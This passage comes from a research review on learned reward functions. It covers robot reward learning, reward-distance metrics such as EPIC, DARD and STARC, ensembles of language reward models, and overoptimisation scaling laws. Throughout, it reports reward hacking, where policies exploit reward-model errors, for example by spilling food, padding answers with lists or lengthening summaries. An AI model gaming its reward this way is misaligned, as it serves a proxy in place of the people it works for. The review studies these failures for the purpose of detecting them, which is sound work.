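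In the feeding task, performance improved steadily with network size when the dataset was large. In the reaching task, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network, and with small datasets larger networks tended to do worse.

The researchers imitated human error by making the simulated annotator choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, give less weight to earlier events, skip pairs in which both recordings were poor, or pick the wrong answer one time in ten. Policies became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. When the annotator used Bradley-Terry probabilities or skipped poor pairs, accuracy was at least as good as with perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry annotator mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the comparisons.

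In these experiments, validation error correlated poorly with policy performance. One reward model with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and was trained on less data. However, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that reward models with better ranking scores led to faster learning in simulated manipulation tasks.

Hiding relevant information did the most damage in feeding. When the reward model received no information about the food, its policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time. A policy with the same limited view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so the task was still possible. The reward model simply had almost nothing to separate a full spoon at the mouth from an empty one. This is close to a tie by construction. (With the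 food information included, the learned reward led to 97.3 per cent success here. That is far better than the 60.3 per cent in the main experiment, probably because the network was larger.)

Scratching remained difficult even with full information, perfect labels, more data, a larger network and no distractors. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact, and limited force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that simple features correlated with success throughout a recording were easier for the network to use.

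### Diagnosing a reward before anyone relies on it

Success rates and average true rewards revealed these failures, but both measures require a definition of success, and developers who learn a reward from comparisons may not be able to write one down. Tien and colleagues also used diagnostics that depend less on such a definition.

Gradient saliency measures how much the learned reward would change if one input rose slightly, at each moment of a recorded trajectory. It requires only the reward network and a trajectory, but someone has to know how the gradient should behave. In feeding, the gradient for the spoon's offset should change sign as the spoon passes the mouth. It stayed positive, so anyone who checks that input can see the error. A small gradient can also be misleading if the input varies widely, as the speed of the spinning arm did, so the researchers also plotted each input's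 range.

Comparing scores in the reaching task requires a reference policy known to be good. The researchers trained theirs on the true reward. Outside an experiment, a developer could instead use a human demonstration and check whether the learned reward scores it below the optimised policy. A person would then have to judge which of the two is really better.

The researchers also measured how far each policy had moved from the data used to train its reward. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data, and used its outputs to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This estimate does not require the true reward. In feeding, it was 45.7 when the food information was hidden and 4.7 when it was available, which agrees with the policies' success rates. But in the same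 task, removing distractors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0 without a corresponding drop in success. A large divergence is therefore a reason to inspect the policy's behaviour, but not proof that the behaviour is bad. The fourth diagnostic, the EPIC distance, requires the true reward to evaluate a learned one.

Tien and colleagues tried subtracting the estimated divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for leaving familiar situations. They tested several penalty weights, and performance got worse. Like the reward, the classifier that estimated the divergence was learned and then fixed before the policy was trained, and the policy appears to have exploited the errors in both.

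### Asking more useful questions

If the data lack the comparisons that would expose an error, the natural remedy is to check the reward in a wider range of situations. A developer can let the policy train for a while, collect comparisons that include its current behaviour, and update the reward. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and trained the reward and policy further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The experiment shows that adding the policy's own behaviour to the data is not always enough, but it was a single small trial, and the paper reasonably recommends more work on interactive methods.

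Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the case where the recordings are fixed and only the comparisons can be chosen. In several of their grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is still exactly when the agent has succeeded, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. Their method selects the recording whose rank would give the model the most information, asks for comparisons to place it in an ordered list, and derives further preferences from the order. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, the method can infer that A is better than C without asking for that comparison.

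In a task with lava in the agent's path, this raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7 over five runs (p = 0.08). In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 when the comparisons were chosen at random (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without the ordered list also led to 6 failures. These results are encouraging but statistically weak. Chen and colleagues also found that random selection needed ten times as many comparison pairs to become equally consistent. Their own method used as many questions to sort its list as it did to compare pairs, so it reduced the total number of questions by a factor closer to five. The method draws on a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot collect comparisons of behaviour that none of them contains.

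A robot can also ask about particular features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people who demonstrate a task attend to some aspects and neglect others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot uses an existing method to identify the neglected features from the demonstrations. It then discards what it had inferred about them and asks people to choose between trajectories that differ in exactly those features.

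With simulated users, the method recovered 13.0 per cent more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions helped, and so did a sentence telling participants which feature to consider, but the researchers had given the system the correct list of neglected features. The method also needs a list of candidate features from the start, and the list here already contained distances to people and objects. The method could correct the weight on such a distance, but it would not reveal that a signed offset should have been a distance.

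Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real robot would be unsafe, and filtering them for safety would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. The same problem makes better coverage difficult in robotics generally. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that robot datasets contain too few failures, partly because failures are expensive to collect and partly because researchers filter them out. The three current robot reward models they examined over-rewarded unsafe, clumsy and superficially successful behaviour. Including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the data improved agreement with human preferences.

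### Reasons and intent

People can also say why they prefer one trajectory to another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model judged 98.0 per cent of comparisons correctly with the training colours, but only 54.0 per cent after the researchers swapped them.

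Their method attaches a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the reward into a part that depends on the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. The stricter of its two versions also pushes the remainder to be equal for both trajectories, so that colour can't account for the preference. When trained on picking and placing together, this version was 82.0 per cent accurate on the picking task with swapped colours, compared with 60.0 per cent for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. Its accuracy was still 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Giving the model trained without reasons more comparisons hardly helped. But a program generated the reasons, which were always relevant, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

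A reward can also fail when the robot meets objects the reward has never been applied to. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class may fail to pack modelling clay. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a language model examples of preferred and non-preferred behaviour and prompts it to infer what the person was trying to achieve. From the paintbrush, it might infer "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the language model uses that description to decide which of them play the same role as an object from training and which are irrelevant. The robot then treats the clay, but not a toothbrush, as it would the paintbrush, and applies its old reward without retraining.

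Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with over 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer. GIFT did 20 per cent better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7 per cent better at placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by similar descriptions, or by using a language model that wasn't given the intent. On a physical robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

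These tests put much less pressure on the reward than a million steps of reinforcement learning did in the feeding task. The reward chooses between given trajectories, or among four candidates on the physical arm, so it has little opportunity to lead the robot into extreme behaviour. GIFT also depends on the language model describing the intent at the right level of generality, and it cannot yet abstain when uncertain. It replaces the identities of objects but leaves positions and movements unchanged, so if the original reward gave a higher score for moving a spoon behind someone's head, it would do the same for a fork.

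## A maze reward that looked correct until it was compared more widely

In the robot tasks, training a policy on the learned reward exposed errors that the test comparisons had missed. But a wrong reward can also pass that check, as Gleave and colleagues showed with their three states A, B and C. Their second example uses a grid of three rows and three columns and two rewards, Path and Cliff. Under both rewards, the best policy takes the middle row if the agent always moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes the top row instead, losing 1 point to avoid the risk of slipping over a cliff and losing 4. Someone who trained agents only on a dry floor would see the same behaviour under both rewards and could conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

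The EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which needs no trained policy, does separate Path and Cliff, putting them 0.27 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple simulated task, a rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards took about four hours. But in a maze, EPIC gave a distance close to zero between one wrong reward and the true reward when the researchers compared them over too few kinds of situation.

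### Building the EPIC distance

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, because two rewards can differ everywhere and still make the same policy best. Doubling a reward, for example, doubles every policy's return and leaves their order unchanged. Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy alone. It adds a bonus that depends on the state s that the agent leaves and the state s′ that it reaches:

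$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here a is the action, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding an agent for progress towards a distant goal. Suppose the cells of a corridor have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there is no discounting. Shaping adds a point for each step forward and subtracts one for each step back, so every route from the first cell to the last earns 3 extra points in total, even if it backtracks.

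The discounted bonuses over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so neither affects which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment. They also proved that any other kind of bonus changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

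EPIC first removes the shaping from both rewards. It replaces each reward R with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping has raised the potential of s by 5, every reward for leaving s is 5 lower, and the second term in the brackets adds the 5 back. The first term does the same job for s′, and the third cancels any constant that someone has added to every reward.

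EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into the Pearson distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, no correlation gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a reward and twice that reward have a distance of 0.

The correlation is an average over transitions, which are single steps from one state to another. Whoever makes the comparison chooses which transitions to include and how often, and this choice is called the coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out a state, the reward in that state may have no effect on the distance.

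### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, under a condition on coverage. Let R be the true reward, π* its best policy, and π̂ the best policy for the learned reward. Then

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

The norm ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The coverage condition requires that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If the best policy under the learned reward spends nearly all its time in a place that makes up a millionth of the coverage distribution, K must be close to a million. If the distribution leaves that place out, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

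Uniform coverage of every conceivable transition keeps K finite, but it can still be large. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, the general limit on K is 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000. With the researchers' discount of 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so even if K is 1, a distance of 0.001 allows a regret of 1.6 times the norm of the reward. In practice, the bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, provided the coverage is adequate, but measuring how much a distance of 0.1 matters takes an experiment.

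Unlike the results of training a policy and watching it, the bound also applies in environments with different dynamics, if the coverage includes the transitions that the best policies make there.

### Six rewards in two mazes

In PointMaze, an agent that moves as a single point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues fitted four rewards to data from the true one. They fitted the first directly to the true reward's values and the second to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations while training a policy. One used only the agent's state as input, and the other also used its actions. The researchers also wrote a faulty reward by hand, called Mirage.

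They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward over three kinds of coverage. Random coverage came from an agent acting at random, and expert coverage from one trained on the true reward. For mixed coverage, the agent had a 5 per cent chance at each step of switching between these two policies. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies with the true reward. The table gives distances multiplied by 1,000. Returns closer to zero are better.

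| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
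| Adversarial, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four fitted rewards in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, and it separated the two that produced good policies from the two that produced bad ones. It did so without using the changed maze, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall.

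The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards returned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as good as the expert, so anyone who watched only those policies would have approved both rewards. Policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did about five or six times worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the first policies made, but not for those a new policy makes while learning.

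Returns are not a perfect measure of a reward either. In the changed maze, training on the reward fitted to comparisons produced better policies than training on the true reward. This can only be an effect of training, since no policy can score higher on the true reward than the policy that is optimal for it.

### The mirage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. The spot is far from the agent and on the opposite side of the wall, so a random agent rarely reaches it. The expert is even less likely to reach it, because the spot is not near the best route to the goal.

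Over random coverage, Mirage's distance was 17.0, less than half that of the best fitted reward. Over expert coverage it was 0.05, the same as the distance measured between the true reward and itself. Both distances were the lowest of the five imperfect rewards. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst fitted reward, which had a distance of at least 776. Mixed coverage raised Mirage's distance to 397, because the expert often took the agent round the wall and the random policy then led it away from the goal.

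This is a tie by averaging, and a simplified calculation shows how it arises. Ignore the shaping step, and suppose that a mirage adds five standard deviations to the reward on a fraction p of the sampled transitions, independently of the true reward. The correlation between the two rewards is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+25\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The distance is 0.018 if the mirage appears in one transition out of 20,000, and 0.40 if it appears in one out of 20. These frequencies are invented, but they give distances close to the measured 0.017 and 0.397. In both cases the reward is equally wrong and an optimised policy would head for the mirage.

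The one warning sign was the wide 95 per cent confidence interval for Mirage's distance over random coverage, which ran from 3.5 to 35.2. The intervals for the fitted rewards were within 1 per cent of their estimates. Such a wide interval suggests that a few rare transitions strongly affect the distance. Over expert coverage, however, this warning sign was absent, because Mirage's interval was as narrow in absolute terms as the true reward's.

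Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad kinds of coverage. One kept a random agent inside a tiny square that excluded the goal, and another followed a policy that went to the corner opposite the goal. The other two drew the start and end of each transition independently, which produced impossible jumps. Mirage had a smaller distance than every fitted reward over all four. Its distance was only 0.06 over one of the distributions with impossible jumps, so sampling a wide range of states is not enough if the samples seldom include the states that matter.

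In this case, the older method of training a policy and watching it would have caught the error, because policies trained on Mirage earned poor returns even in the original maze. The policy's own behaviour is therefore an obvious addition to the coverage. The regret bound also supports adding it, since the bound is tightest when the coverage resembles the behaviour of the best policies for the two rewards. But this requires the training that EPIC was meant to avoid, and it fails if training never finds the mirage. As Gleave and colleagues say, any method that treats a reward as a black box can only predict what happens on the transitions it tests.

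Mirage is also an artificial case, which the researchers designed to defeat their own distance. It shows that a near-zero distance can be badly misleading, but not how often learned rewards contain spots like Mirage's. The spinning robot arm shows that at least some learned rewards assign high values to behaviour missing from their data.

### What no amount of data can reveal

Better data could rule out Mirage, since an annotator could compare a visit to the mirage with a visit to the goal. But some differences between rewards can't be detected from a given kind of data, however much of it is collected. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify these differences in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume unlimited data and a learner that knows exactly how people produce it, then ask which rewards would lead to the same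 data. If more than one would, the reward is "partially identifiable".

| Unlimited data of this kind | Differences between rewards that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert, including every equally good action | Any that leave the same actions best in every state |
| The policy of an expert who errs at random, but less often when an error costs more | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
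| The exact total reward of every possible episode | Shaping in which the potential is zero at every starting state; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping in which every starting state has the same potential; rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards on impossible transitions; positive rescaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

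Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones here because the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart two options are in value. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order. For example, suppose three episodes are worth 0, 2 and 3 under one reward and 0, 1 and 3 under another. Both rewards give the same order, and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst episode is worth 1.5 under either. But the middle episode is better than the gamble under the first reward and worse under the second.

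Most of the other gaps in the table are harmless if the developer only wants the best policy for the environment that the data came from. Shaping, for instance, doesn't change that policy. But the gaps may no longer be harmless if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to the left or the right room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each room has the same average as a reward of 11 for the left and −9 for the right, so the two can't be told apart from an expert's policy. If the door to the left room then jams and the action always leads to the right, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives −9.

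Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data do not determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, a learned reward that fits the data perfectly can still give an action any average reward wherever the dynamics have changed. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the agent's next state as well as its current state and action. Combining data from several environments can narrow the range of rewards that fit.

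These results describe the best case, but real datasets are finite and real people don't err exactly as the model assumes. A reward learned from real comparisons can therefore be wrong in ways the table doesn't list, including the way Mirage is wrong.

### Later distances

EPIC's shaping step needs the reward for jumps between arbitrary pairs of states, most of which can't happen. A hand-written formula can handle these jumps, but a learned reward gives them arbitrary scores because its training data has no examples of, say, a home robot teleporting across a room. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in a task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One learned reward had a distance of 690 from the true reward over random coverage (again multiplied by 1,000), although policies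 trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. When the researchers fitted a similar reward to data that included impossible jumps, its distance was 14.4.

Their replacement, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to restrict the averages to plausible steps:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

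In DARD, unlike in EPIC, S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is a state that it could reach from s′. With this change, the learned reward's distance fell from 690 to 28.4. In a task with a robot arm, EPIC measured a distance from the true reward of 165 for a reward fitted to comparisons and 182 for one fitted to values, although their policies had returns of 32.8 and 82.3, respectively. DARD correctly placed the reward fitted to values closer to the true reward.

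DARD did worse than EPIC in the maze, however. When Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward fitted to values over random coverage, DARD gave a distance of 195 and EPIC gave 14.8. Neighbouring positions in the maze have almost the same reward, so much of what remains after DARD subtracts the local averages is noise. When the researchers made each time step five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 16.3. DARD also stays closer to the coverage distribution than EPIC does, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a mirage that the coverage misses.

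Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to both EPIC and DARD. EPIC's bound compares regret with the norm of the true reward, but that norm can be huge even when the best and worst policies in an environment earn almost the same. They argue that regret should be measured against the gap between what those two policies earn, and prove that EPIC gives no bound of that kind. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. They show that DARD has a similar fault, because rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it.

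The STARC distances remove shaping and also ignore how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes, which is one of the differences that an expert's policy can't reveal. One version subtracts the value V of a fixed policy π, such as a random one:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. That distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If d is the distance and the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then under the true reward

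$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d,$$

where U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such pair of policies really does have a large regret. EPIC has no such lower bound. If every action leads to a random state, for example, all policies are equally good, and no error in the reward matters.

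In 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, when it should have been zero, and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order was still correct, but a developer could not have used the number itself as a guarantee.

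In a small environment, a developer can calculate a STARC distance over every transition, so the calculation can't miss a mirage. If the developer estimates the distance from samples instead, the estimate can miss the same rare states that EPIC can.

It also takes a lot of computation, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025). Estimating V requires repeated passes over the environment, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy. But Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation. Both descriptions can be fair, since evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one but harder than averaging a few samples.

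Nyanhongo and colleagues address a different problem, that a dataset often contains only a small share of the possible transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of starting state and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. EPIC's averages then depend on unrecorded rewards. The shaping also fails to cancel if the states where transitions start have a different average potential from those where they end. They propose a distance called SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), which adds further averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to such gaps. They report that it was better than earlier distances at identifying rewards from the same agent, in tests that ranged from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II. SRRD makes better use of the sampled transitions, but it can't supply the reward at a mirage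 that the sample leaves out.

### Comparing rewards without the true one

All these distances compare two rewards, and outside experiments the true one is usually missing. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a trusted stand-in, such as a reward model fitted to a much larger set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, then

$$D(\text{learned},\text{true}) \;\le\; D(\text{learned},\text{stand-in}) + \varepsilon.$$

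If the learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in and the stand-in is within ε = 0.05 of the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. This is useful when many rewards need checking and the true reward is available but takes a lot of resources to consult. Someone still has to establish ε, and all the distances have to use the same coverage distribution. If that distribution comes from the expert in the maze, Mirage would have an ε of 0.00005 and would qualify as an excellent stand-in.

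When there is no stand-in either, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different techniques or from different data. They expect larger clusters of similar rewards to be more likely to be correct, since several methods have arrived at a similar result. That is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but rewards fitted to the same recordings may share gaps that comparing them on those recordings would not reveal.

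## Language reward models that agree on test data and then diverge

Several reward models fitted to the same data may share mistakes, but they can also differ in ways that don't show up in the data. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 2 and 1 fit a preference exactly as well as 102 and 101. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks the answers to a prompt. But if a developer combines several models whose scores have different zero points, the median or minimum of those scores is meaningless.

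Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher. A gap of 0.1 between the two scores counts the same as a gap of 10, although the first implies a 52 per cent chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer and the second implies near certainty.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far reward models can diverge when their training is almost identical. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

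Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. In the third, the reward model learned from labelled examples to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table gives the mean accuracy on validation data and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
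|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

These figures give a developer little reason to prefer one of the 25 to another. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This was true at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies.

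Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. The scores are stronger evidence of error. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen answer significantly lower than the model that chose it did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it closer to how the chooser did, so they shared more of its errors. The gap did not disappear in the larger models.

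Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure gives reliable results on held-out data from the same source but variable results elsewhere. A developer could detect it before deployment by scoring the chosen answers with a second reward model, provided the two models came from different pretraining runs.

### Best-of-n selection and the KL penalty

Best-of-n selection samples n answers from an unchanged language model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. As n grows, it becomes more likely that one of the answers has a score that is much too high. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and can lead it to give answers that it would hardly ever have given before.

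The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If a new policy drops answers that made up half of the old policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its KL divergence from the old policy is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reduce the reward by λ times the KL divergence, so a higher λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. This penalty limits how much the policy can exploit an error in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the error, and it also discourages real improvements.

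Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from their policies every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, particularly when λ was low, and it was substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds. The policy had become tuned to one reward model and was producing summaries that the others no longer ranked the same way. This is an example of policy-induced shift.

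### What ensembles fixed

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores using the mean, median, minimum, or mean minus the standard deviation. They first added a term to the training loss that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero, so that the models' scores had a comparable zero point. The models in a "pretrain ensemble" had different pretraining seeds, while the models in a "finetune ensemble" shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning.

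On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the initial policy 85.3 per cent of the time on average. A finetune ensemble raised this to 87.3 per cent and a pretrain ensemble to 90 per cent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors it was used to detect. A second evaluation used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles helped under this evaluation too, but it showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose win rate fell as they moved further from the initial policy.

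Even pretrain ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. When policies were trained to be helpful, the share of their answers containing lists rose to around half under the ensemble and under three of its members. The preference data gave almost no reason to reward lists, since they appeared in about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries that copied more, but even those were much shorter than the policy's. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors.

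An ensemble lowers the score of a doubtful answer only if its members disagree about it. They tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from those data. Comparing the length, list use and copying in the policy's outputs with those in the answers people preferred would have caught these failures early. This simple check doesn't require the true reward, but someone has to think of the right features to count.

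Using models from different developers isn't always enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on math with a reward averaged over evaluators from four model families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. However, one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was not fully independent of it.

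*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that pairwise correlations between evaluators do not determine how often all of them fail together, so low correlation doesn't guarantee protection. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

### The overoptimisation curve

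To measure how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold reward followed

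$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more data raised the gold reward, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped very little. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so the same KL limit can allow different amounts of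 optimization depending on the method.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed noise, independent of a normally distributed true reward, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise but the gold reward would never decline. The gold reward did decline, so the errors must have had some other form.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n selection still works perfectly if every score is wrong by the same amount.

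Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the gain Δ in true reward satisfies

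$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

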